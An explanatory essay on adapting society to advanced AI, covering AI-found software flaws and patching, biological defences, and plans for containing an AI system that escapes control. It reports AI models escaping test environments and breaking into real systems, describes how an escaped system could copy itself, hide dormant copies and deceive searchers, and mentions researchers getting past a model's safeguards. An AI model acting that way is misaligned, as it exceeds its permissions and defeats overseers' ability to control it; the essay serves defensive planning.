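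Society can adapt through avoidance, defence or remedy. Avoidance makes a dangerous use less likely by denying attackers something they need or by threatening to punish them. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when one does. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal sends someone a fake message written specially for them. A company can keep its staff's contact details private (avoidance), train employees to spot such messages (defence), and store false documents among the real ones so that a thief can't tell which to trust (remedy).

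The effects multiply, as they do with layers of defence. If criminals make 200 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs $100,000, halving all three numbers cuts the company's yearly loss from $1 million to $125,000.

### An attack on a power grid

Hackers have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities without help from AI, but the attacks needed a state's resources. Bernardi and colleagues consider a future in which AI lets a small terrorist group do the same. Such a group might be more willing to attack than a state because it has less to fear from retaliation.

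Avoidance would include international agreements to track and prosecute attackers, and better detection of intruders in a utility's network before they act. The threat of prison probably does little to deter terrorists, so finding intruders early matters more here than it would against ordinary thieves. For defence, the utility could use AI to find and repair flaws in its software, and utilities could warn each other of attacks. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, spare equipment, compensation for victims and practice at restarting the grid.

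Choosing these measures once isn't enough, because the models keep changing. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best ones into practice and measure how well they work.

In the first step, a grid utility works out which equipment an attacker could reach and what current models could do to it. Some of the information is available before a model exists, from the size of its training run and the data it will learn from. Tests before release provide more, as do later reports of how people use the model and what goes wrong. In the second step, the utility weighs each measure's cost and how much it would disrupt ordinary work.

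The third step might be a drill. If it shows that engineers need two days to restore power to a district but the local hospital has fuel for only one, the backup plan has failed, and the cycle begins again with a more accurate picture of the risk. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle, so a country with a large stockpile but no way to notice new threats would not be very resilient.

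They give three reasons why adaptation stalls even when some people know what to do. The people who need to act may not share that understanding, institutions may lack the money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers became widely understood. The record with cars is more encouraging, though improvement there also took decades. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles grew, thanks to measures such as seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving.

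### The adaptation buffer

Toner adds a deadline, which is the end of the adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when attackers can do it, so society has to get through the cycle at least once in that time.

Society can lengthen the buffer by keeping the most capable new models private for a while, so that it ends later, or by forecasting dangers better, so that it starts earlier. Some companies run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a biological weapon. Suppose a model comes out in April and anyone can download an equivalent in August. Defenders have four months if nobody saw the danger before April, but seven if testers saw it coming in January. Delaying the downloadable model until November would also give them seven months, but that would require control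 over foreign developers.

Forecasts help only if they are specific enough to act on. A hospital knows what to fix if it is warned that models will soon be able to break into a particular type of medical device, but it learns very little from a warning that AI will get better at hacking.

Toner lists several ways the strategy could fail. AI could advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, along with economic and political upheaval. The buffer for a single threat could be too short, or the necessary changes too hard to make. Someone could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Toner still thinks using the available time well is better than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

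### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

This idea was tested in cybersecurity in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and build complete attacks on them without human help. The company kept the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

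About 50 partners had access by May. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools this powerful. The roughly 200 partners are a small fraction of that number, but many of them make software that others depend on, and one repair by Microsoft protects everyone who installs it.

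Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. It is hard to say how many of the other flaws the partners found remain unfixed, since companies can repair their own products without announcing it.

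#### How many flaws did people fix?

The public record is much better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it, and large companies build on it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and keeps a public count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the number of reports and fixes in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

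| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes a day. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

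The danger is probably smaller than the backlog suggests. Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, in many cases because the maintainers wanted them that way, so some of the flaws may not be real. Other reports are duplicates or describe flaws too minor to matter much. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

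VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, counts only 217 fixes in November. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck uses the entries Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed", while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is therefore the better estimate, though it may still be too low because Anthropic can miss repairs that maintainers make quietly.

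VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. It treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But maintainers had the chance to fix many of these flaws before the details became public, so the low number could also mean that the repair programme worked.

Anthropic says that finding flaws is no longer the hard part. People still have to confirm each one, write a report, design a repair and get users to install it. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. By contrast, business customers using Claude Security, a separate tool built on a less capable model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster mostly because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. TNW (2026) reports that in August the company offered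 $35 million in credits for open-source security, including grants for repairs. This helps with repairs, where the shortage is, but credits for AI services only partly substitute for more maintainers.

#### When did other models catch up?

OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview's hacking ability in less than a month. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed the British institute's 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two. By July, according to The Decoder, four closed models available to the public had passed the same test, and the best succeeded six or seven times out of ten. The testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users would face.

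In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it succeeded in 50 of 410 test attempts to attack part of the Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Its safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests.

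On this evidence, the public buffer lasted a little over four months. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the first downloadable one came sooner than the forecast suggested. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has some interest in stressing the danger of Z.ai's model. The broader index Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is less alarming. If the lag Barry measured runs from the model's release, GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos Preview in overall hacking ability.

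Glasswing used the delay fairly well for large companies but poorly for volunteers. By 8 September, some weeks after GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic had recorded only 202 open-source flaws as fixed. Still, without the delay, attackers could have started attacking the same software in April, before Mozilla and the others had repaired anything.

### The PHP emergency

Defenders had to move much faster in October 2026, after security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

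News of the flaws had leaked early, and site owners worried that attackers would use AI to exploit them before the repairs were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This was avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, because attackers can't exploit a page they can't reach. It had a serious drawback, since readers couldn't reach the page either.

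By 26 October, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as bait, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Working attacks were therefore circulating within five days of the repairs, though nobody had yet reported large-scale break-ins.

The defenders seem to have won the first five days, partly because they found the flaws first, but their victory is less complete than it looks. The BBC has staff who can restrict a website at short notice, but a small shop that paid someone to build its site in 2019 may not know that the site uses PHP. Attackers can also break in unnoticed and do the damage later, so the lack of reports by 26 October is only moderately good evidence that few had succeeded.

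Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had become an open model in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and there was little public evidence of new harm. After a critical flaw in PHP and a run of others that some called "Black October", Lambert (2026) largely kept to this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. The absence of a catastrophe counts against the most dramatic warnings. A working exploit is only one part of an attack, and a criminal with a Firefox exploit must still set up a website and get people to visit it. But two or three months is a short trial, because criminals also need time to adopt new tools.

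### How long does a repair take to reach a hospital?

Developers took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, according to Anthropic. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install the repair, which often takes longer.

Leaving aside errors and misuse, one in five of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* began with attackers exploiting a flaw, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). Verizon also studied flaws in the devices that connect organisations to the internet, such as firewalls. Organisations completely fixed only about 54 percent of these during the year, taking a median of 32 days. Two weeks to write a repair and 32 days to install it add up to about a month and a half, well within a buffer of four months. But a somewhat longer buffer would not have been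 enough to get the other 46 percent fixed.

In March 2017, Microsoft released an update that repaired a serious flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later, a self-spreading program called WannaCry used the flaw to lock computers around the world. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England, many of which had not installed the update.

Installing an update can be difficult even for a competent organisation. A hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software in a scanner, and a power company may have to stop a machine to update the computer that controls it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that many systems stay unpatched for months or years, and that developers of industrial machinery software may lack access to models like Mythos. Small organisations often have nobody responsible for installing updates.

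A published fix also helps attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. Jim Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, calls it "a complete blueprint" in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. Programmers have long known about the patch gap, the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines, but AI makes it more dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, which relied on this gap, worked against six recent versions of the browser. Kumari reports that in another test, a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into an attack with eight hours of work, 20 minutes of human attention and about $20 of computing.

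Repairs therefore protect organisations that install them quickly but can expose those that don't. If 1,000 hospitals use software with a flaw and 540 install the repair within a month, the published repair gives attackers a good description of how to break into the other 460. Publishing is still the better choice if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway, and cheap hacking models make that likely. But a programme that finds thousands of flaws can leave the slowest organisations worse off, at least for a time.

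Organisations that update slowly can protect themselves better with measures that don't depend on a particular patch. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, changing insecure default settings and keeping logs that can reveal an intruder. A clinic can take these steps before anyone knows which flaw an attacker will use. It can also keep offline copies of its records, which would have helped against WannaCry.

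### Could biology keep up?

People cannot be made immune overnight the way software can be updated. Toner suggests several biological defences, including screening of DNA orders, monitoring for disease, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines and treatments. She is not a specialist, and her list is only a sketch. The defences differ greatly in how long they take to put in place and in whether they require knowing the pathogen in advance.

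DNA screening is the fastest defense to change. Somebody who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually try to buy DNA, and suppliers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. An attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so the effectiveness of screening depends heavily on how many suppliers take part. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included screening rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and called for revised rules that May. Screening software also needs updating. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software missed many of them. After an update, it caught nearly all the designs that seemed most likely to work.

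Monitoring for outbreaks gives every later measure more time, though it doesn't prevent an attack. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found twelve days sooner is a sixteenth of the size. Laboratories can look for known viruses in sewage fairly easily, but spotting an unknown one costs more because it requires reading all the genetic material in a sample and looking for anything that shouldn't be there. A useful network would probably take years to build, so a government that starts only after a dangerous model appears would be too late.

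Protective equipment works against almost any germ that spreads through the air, and manufacturers already know how to make it. The main obstacle is paying for masks that may never be used. In early 2020 the American national stockpile held about 1 percent of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

Vaccines take the longest. Chinese scientists published the sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines that December. New Zealand's vaccination campaign then took most of another year. The 100 Days Mission, an international effort, aims to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be a big improvement, but the work of manufacturing the vaccine and giving it to billions of people would remain.

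Comparing these times to the buffer is also difficult because scientists can't make a vaccine against an engineered virus until they know what the virus is, and they may find out only from the first patients. Programmers, by contrast, can repair a flaw before anyone attacks it, because the flaw is already in the code. For a new pathogen, the buffer is useful mainly for building general capacity, such as factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, or drugs that work against whole families of viruses. A known pathogen such as smallpox is easier to prepare for, because governments can stockpile the right vaccine in advance.

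Toner thinks the buffer for known pathogens has already begun. Early in 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. An attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill, so the biological buffer may last much longer than four months. Governments would need that extra time because almost everything on the list takes longer than installing an update.

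### Why do governments underinvest in resilience?

Restrictions on AI companies reduce the risk only from companies that obey them. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience works wherever an attack comes from. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a foreign government using its own model, a criminal using a downloaded one, or a teenager using no AI. Better screening of DNA orders similarly helps protect against a skilled biologist who doesn't use AI.

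They support this with the history of the internet. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. In response, companies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people who reported flaws, and distributed repairs faster, but governments didn't restrict access to computers. Later, programmers built automated tools that could search for flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to the systems they were testing.

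The history is a good reason to expect adaptation, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly adaptation will happen. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a while and that government help might have reduced the damage. The older tools also mostly just found flaws, and people had to work out how to exploit them, whereas the newest models can do both.

The two researchers suspect that governments don't pay for more resilience, despite its usefulness, because too many people have to cooperate. A legislature must provide money, agencies must work together, and somebody must get warnings and help to thousands of schools, hospitals and local governments. The American federal government isn't good at this, because so many participants can block or delay a decision. By contrast, a president acting alone can order restrictions on a few AI companies, which is also morally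 satisfying because it puts the burden on the firms that created the risk. Even measures with support on both sides of the AI debate, such as transparency rules and independent audits, had led to no concrete federal action when the researchers wrote.

This explanation only partly fits the repair backlog, since no legislature delayed those repairs. The maintainers do the work, and the benefits go mostly to strangers. Like a secure laboratory, a repair to a shared program protects countries that paid nothing for it, so even an efficient government has a reason to let others pay.

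Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, offers governments a more selfish reason to pay for preparation. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become routine, and argues that a country should care about its net benefit from AI. If one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 45 to accidents and attacks, while a slower one gains 80 and loses 15, the slower country is ahead by 10 a year. The argument could appeal to politicians who care more about competing with China than about safety, but it works best for defences whose benefits stay within the country, such as backup power, and gives governments little reason to fund the volunteers who maintain the world's shared software.

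### Attackers need only one success

A long-standing objection to relying on defence is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everyone all the time. The Cloud Security Alliance made a version of this argument in April, warning that attackers would benefit disproportionately because organisations had built their repair processes for a slower pace. IT Brew quotes the alliance's prediction that security teams would probably be overwhelmed in the near term.

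The objection's arithmetic is correct. If 10,000 hospitals each have a 99 percent chance of being well protected, about 100 will be vulnerable, and AI makes it easy to test all 10,000 for weaknesses. More spending might reduce the number to ten but is unlikely to reduce it to zero.

The odds can favour the defender inside a single network. The British test involved 32 steps, and a defender who notices an intruder at any one of them may be able to stop the attack. If each step carries a 5 percent chance of detection, an attacker has only a 19 percent chance of completing all 32. If the chance is 10 percent, the attacker succeeds about 3 percent of the time. These figures assume that the chances are independent, which they won't be in practice, because an intruder who knows how to avoid one alarm can probably avoid others. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a model's success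 there overstates what it would do against a hospital that monitors its systems, but is useful evidence of what it could do against a hospital that doesn't.

Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do, which the objection ignores. An attack that closes one hospital for two days is a serious crime, but a country can survive it, and other hospitals can learn from it. Remedy is meant for attacks like this. The danger is greater when many sites depend on the same program, as with PHP, because an attacker who succeeds once can repeat the attack on thousands of them within hours. Defenders get some of the same advantage, since a single repair can protect all of those sites if their owners install it.

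Even if a thousand DNA suppliers screen their orders properly, one that doesn't could let a customer make a contagious virus that spreads to other people. Masks and early detection can still keep an outbreak small, so defenders get more than one chance to stop it. But they have to be ready in places that had no part in the screening failure, and many of those places will have had neither the money nor the warning to prepare.

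## What can be done about an AI system that has escaped control?

A hospital that repairs its software protects itself against people who use AI to attack it. But if an AI system has escaped its developer's control, there may be nobody to arrest or threaten. The system might also be able to copy itself, hide, and adapt to attempts to stop it, and few other hazards can do all three.

Copying can quickly undo a nearly complete clean-up. Suppose responders delete 99 percent of a system's 1,000 copies in a day. If the remaining ten double in number every day, there are more than 1,000 again within a week. Hiding makes it hard to tell when the clean-up is finished. The smallpox campaign could look for patients and conclude that the disease was gone after a long enough period without any. Responders who see no activity from an AI system can't tell whether they have deleted the last copy or one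 is waiting.

WannaCry, the program that disrupted English hospitals in 2017, spread by copying itself but could not adapt. A researcher noticed that each copy looked up a particular web address before attacking, and registered that address, which stopped most of the spread. An AI system that could rewrite its own code might remove such a weakness as soon as the first few copies failed.

### Escapes during testing

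In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

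These incidents fell short of loss of control, but they show how long people can take to notice and understand what a model is doing. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One of its teams had seen some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. They cleaned up the affected system and resumed testing, and the behaviour returned within days. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. It then locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible.

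Anthropic had trouble finding its own cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company missed a fourth break-in when it searched 141,000 test transcripts, then widened the search to 481 million and found no more. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine transcripts and question its staff. The company held all these records itself. Searching strangers' computers would be much harder, especially if the system was trying to hide.

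### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

Most AI safety research aims to prevent an escape. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, plans what people should do after one. The plan covers only catastrophes. If regaining control would be extremely costly, people need to contain the system, eliminate the threat and recover from the damage, in that order. If it would be impossible, no response can help, and people need to change the world beforehand so that control could be regained after the same escape, even at extreme cost.

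Gruetzemacher then separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system is trying to undermine human control, from accidental ones, in which no system is. In an accidental case, thousands of AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than anyone can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from each other should stop the trouble, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which would do this automatically when a measurement passes a set limit. American stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when their readings leave the safe range. After a breaker trips, people can investigate and switch everything back on. A breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected.

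An adversarial system would look for a way around the breaker. For such a system, Gruetzemacher proposes a ladder of increasingly severe measures, adapted from nuclear strategy. More senior officials have to authorise each higher step, and nobody reverses a step without first verifying that the threat is gone. The table shows the three classes of response.

| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
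| 0: little disruption to infrastructure | Automatic off switches, limits on how fast AI can act, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it |
| 1: serious restrictions | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, an international response |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in many countries at once | Shutting down power and factories, even at catastrophic cost |

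The Hugging Face break-in needed only class 0 measures because OpenAI could end the tests itself. Class 0 measures go up to disrupting a single data centre. Gruetzemacher expects the measures needed beyond that to be much larger in scale, since a system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in just two or three. The best time to act is therefore right after an escape, when even a very capable system may still depend on a few computers that people can identify.

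Roughly, officials should use a measure when the incident threatens at least as much damage as the measure would cause. Suppose a class 1 shutdown would cause 10 units of damage and an escaped system would cause 100. If the shutdown is sure to work, it is worthwhile once officials think there is more than a 10 percent chance that the threat is real. If the shutdown has only a 50 percent chance of working, that threshold rises to 20 percent.

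Gruetzemacher asks for very high confidence before a class 2 shutdown, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, but acknowledges that nobody may be able to reach that confidence in time. This standard is hard to defend by expected loss. If a shutdown were sure to work but would kill one billion people, it would reduce expected deaths whenever the system had more than a one in eight chance of killing all eight billion. Few officials would act on those odds, but they might be right not to, because their estimate would be very unreliable.

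The scheme fits slow accidents badly. Gruetzemacher counts gradual dependence on AI as accidental, so the scheme would call for circuit breakers. But a circuit breaker trips only when a limit is crossed, and an institution that loses its skills over ten years may never cross an obvious one.

Gruetzemacher also admits that the framework leaves out how to detect an incident and how to tell an accident from an attack. Responders need to do both before they can choose a column of the table. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found a related gap in AI companies' published safety frameworks, which contain no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant resources before anyone detects it.

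### Why a shutdown does not end the danger

Turning off a network can stop an AI system from acting while leaving it intact. If people then turn the network back on, the system can act again, and it may have learned from its first attempt. Gruetzemacher therefore insists on eliminating the threat before anyone relaxes containment.

Regaining control could be fairly easy after an accident. Engineers might only need to disable whatever let the agents coordinate, then restart the machines in a safe mode that runs only diagnostics. But an adversarial system could have prepared for the shutdown by leaving dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, set to restart when life returned to normal. It could also try to deceive or persuade the people searching for it. OpenAI's clean-up in early July failed in a similar way on a far smaller scale, because the company repaired the affected system but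 resumed testing the same models.

The shutdown does damage for as long as the search continues. Suppose it does 1 unit of damage a day and a second escape would do 100. Another day of searching is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance that a copy survives by more than one percentage point. The first days of searching would probably lower it by much more than that, but later searching would find less and less, so a government following this rule would turn the network back on while some danger remained.

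Gruetzemacher says the only sure method is to keep the infrastructure off indefinitely or replace it, but doubts that anyone would do so unless the incident had already come close to destroying humanity.

### Preparing for a shutdown

One kind of preparation relies on physical and mathematical obstacles rather than on outwitting the system, so containment stays possible however capable the system is. For example, robots could have a hardware check that stops them working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from computers under human control. Power stations could keep a manual shutdown that no software can override, and require two people to be physically present for a restart. Gruetzemacher would also monitor equipment for making pathogens, because many accounts of an AI takeover involve an engineered disease.

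These measures have drawbacks. A robot that needs authorisation will also stop during an ordinary network failure, and the computers that issue the codes become an obvious target. The list of measures also has to be nearly complete, because a system blocked from hijacking one company's robots may be able to use another's. Gruetzemacher thinks compiling the list would take many experts and never really end, and does not know which organisation could manage it.

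The other kind of preparation makes a shutdown survivable, with food reserves, medical supplies and backup power. In the earlier calculation, if reserves cut the damage from a class 1 shutdown from 10 units to 3, officials can justify it at a 3 percent chance of a real threat instead of 10 percent. Preparation therefore makes them more willing to use containment, and they can act sooner, while there are fewer copies to find. But because they are acting on weaker evidence, they will also order more shutdowns for false alarms.

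Gruetzemacher argues that preparation could also deter an adversarial system, because a takeover is harder to plan when people have credible ways to resist it. This seems plausible for a system that can wait, but less convincing for one that expects to be replaced soon. Gruetzemacher recognises that such a system might take significant risks.

Gruetzemacher also calls resilience politically tractable, because it doesn't require anyone to slow AI development or solve alignment. It would face less organised opposition than a halt, and food reserves would also help in a war or after a volcanic eruption. But low opposition doesn't guarantee funding. Researchers have studied for years how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and Gruetzemacher notes that no state has acted on their findings.

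### A system that has already spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers the worst case, in which a hostile system is spreading around the world and the United States has no time to negotiate with other countries. Vermeer examines three actions the United States might conceivably take alone.

The most extreme option is an electromagnetic pulse. Nuclear warheads exploded high above the ground would create sudden voltages in wires and could destroy electronics over a wide area. But one explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres may be fairly well shielded. The power grid is not, so the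 attack could leave the computers intact while cutting power to hospitals. Cutting the power might still hinder the AI system, but the attack would also cripple equipment people needed to fight it. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear states, which might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option.

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the system from copying itself further and its copies from coordinating. The internet has no central switch. The United States could try to take control of the companies that carry most international traffic, but most of them are probably based abroad. Shutting down the top level of the directory that translates web addresses into numerical ones might be easier, because American organisations run most of it. After about a day, most lookups would fail. The internet would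 then be nearly unusable for people, but an AI system could still use the numerical addresses directly.

Governments could also disconnect physical links. A few large exchanges carry a disproportionate share of traffic, so closing 10 to 20 of them and some undersea cables would probably disrupt most of it. Satellites and private links would keep working. Slower connections would still help somewhat, because copying the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights would take about three hours at a gigabit per second but 13 days at a hundredth of that speed. However, short messages between copies already running would still get through easily.

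Vermeer stresses that even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

The remaining option is to fight the system with specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power the hostile system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the system and delete them. It would have an advantage because it could use whole data centres openly, while the hostile system had to take computing power from other people's devices. But a program under tight human control might be too constrained to win, and one with enough freedom to win could itself escape control. An off switch would help people shut down the vermin afterwards, but the hostile system might find and use it first.

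Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they are highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them only after containment, to eliminate the threat, because they don't immediately cut off the power, networks or computers the system relies on.

Vermeer finds no reliable way to defeat a system that has spread worldwide, and concludes that this makes prevention even more important. The assessment deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, which do far less collateral damage and could work well if countries had agreed on them in advance. Gruetzemacher was one of the paper's reviewers, so the broad agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

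### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

In 2025 RAND also tested how American officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, each with different participants, who played the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned that a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

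The participants struggled most with deciding whom to respond to. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If an AI system had acted alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not do both, but some steps made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

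The Hugging Face break-in suggests that this difficulty is realistic. Hugging Face suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated, but only OpenAI's own investigation confirmed the source. OpenAI had the records and was willing to admit responsibility, but a government in a crisis with China might have no such records and face a culprit unwilling to admit what it did.

Participants in all four exercises wanted to shut down the affected machines but found that the government had little ability to do so. They did not know which machines were most at risk, private companies owned many of them, and foreign manufacturers had built some. They also said the country had not done the thinking needed for a response plan. They wanted backups for essential services, a secure way to communicate in case the AI had compromised ordinary phones and email, and a private channel to China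 set up before any crisis.

Participants in two of the exercises also discussed the problem of what to tell civilians. Some would have encouraged people to destroy dangerous machines, while others worried that civilians would smash equipment the country needed.

The exercises are better at revealing missing plans than at predicting how a real crisis would go. The designers decided that the AI had already spread through the world's networks, so the participants' pessimism about stopping it partly reflects the scenario. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the same exercise. But people who have never been officials can still correctly identify a missing plan, and Smith and colleagues' participants included people who had held some of the jobs they were playing.

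### Britain's argument over an off switch

In May 2026 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the government one of the powers those participants lacked. A minister could shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the amendment, along with Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. A data centre could reopen only once it had reduced the risk and set up monitoring.

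Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords in September, arguing that the government has no clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the idea, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. The government said that companies were responsible for making their products safe and that it was considering whether the most serious risks called for more targeted measures.

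Closing a particular data centre can be useful without turning off AI everywhere, especially in the short period when an escaped system may still depend on a few identifiable machines. If some of those machines are in Britain, only Britain can lawfully order them to be turned off. An international shutdown would also require each country to be able to act on its own territory. The government is right that a British power would do little against a system running mostly abroad, but the case for the amendments mostly doesn't depend on stopping such a system.

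In most emergencies, the data centre's operator would presumably cooperate. A minister's power to order machines disconnected would matter if the operator refused, or hesitated for fear of being sued by its other customers. The operator's duty to install equipment and rehearse could be more valuable than this power, because an order achieves little if nobody at the data centre knows which machines to disconnect.

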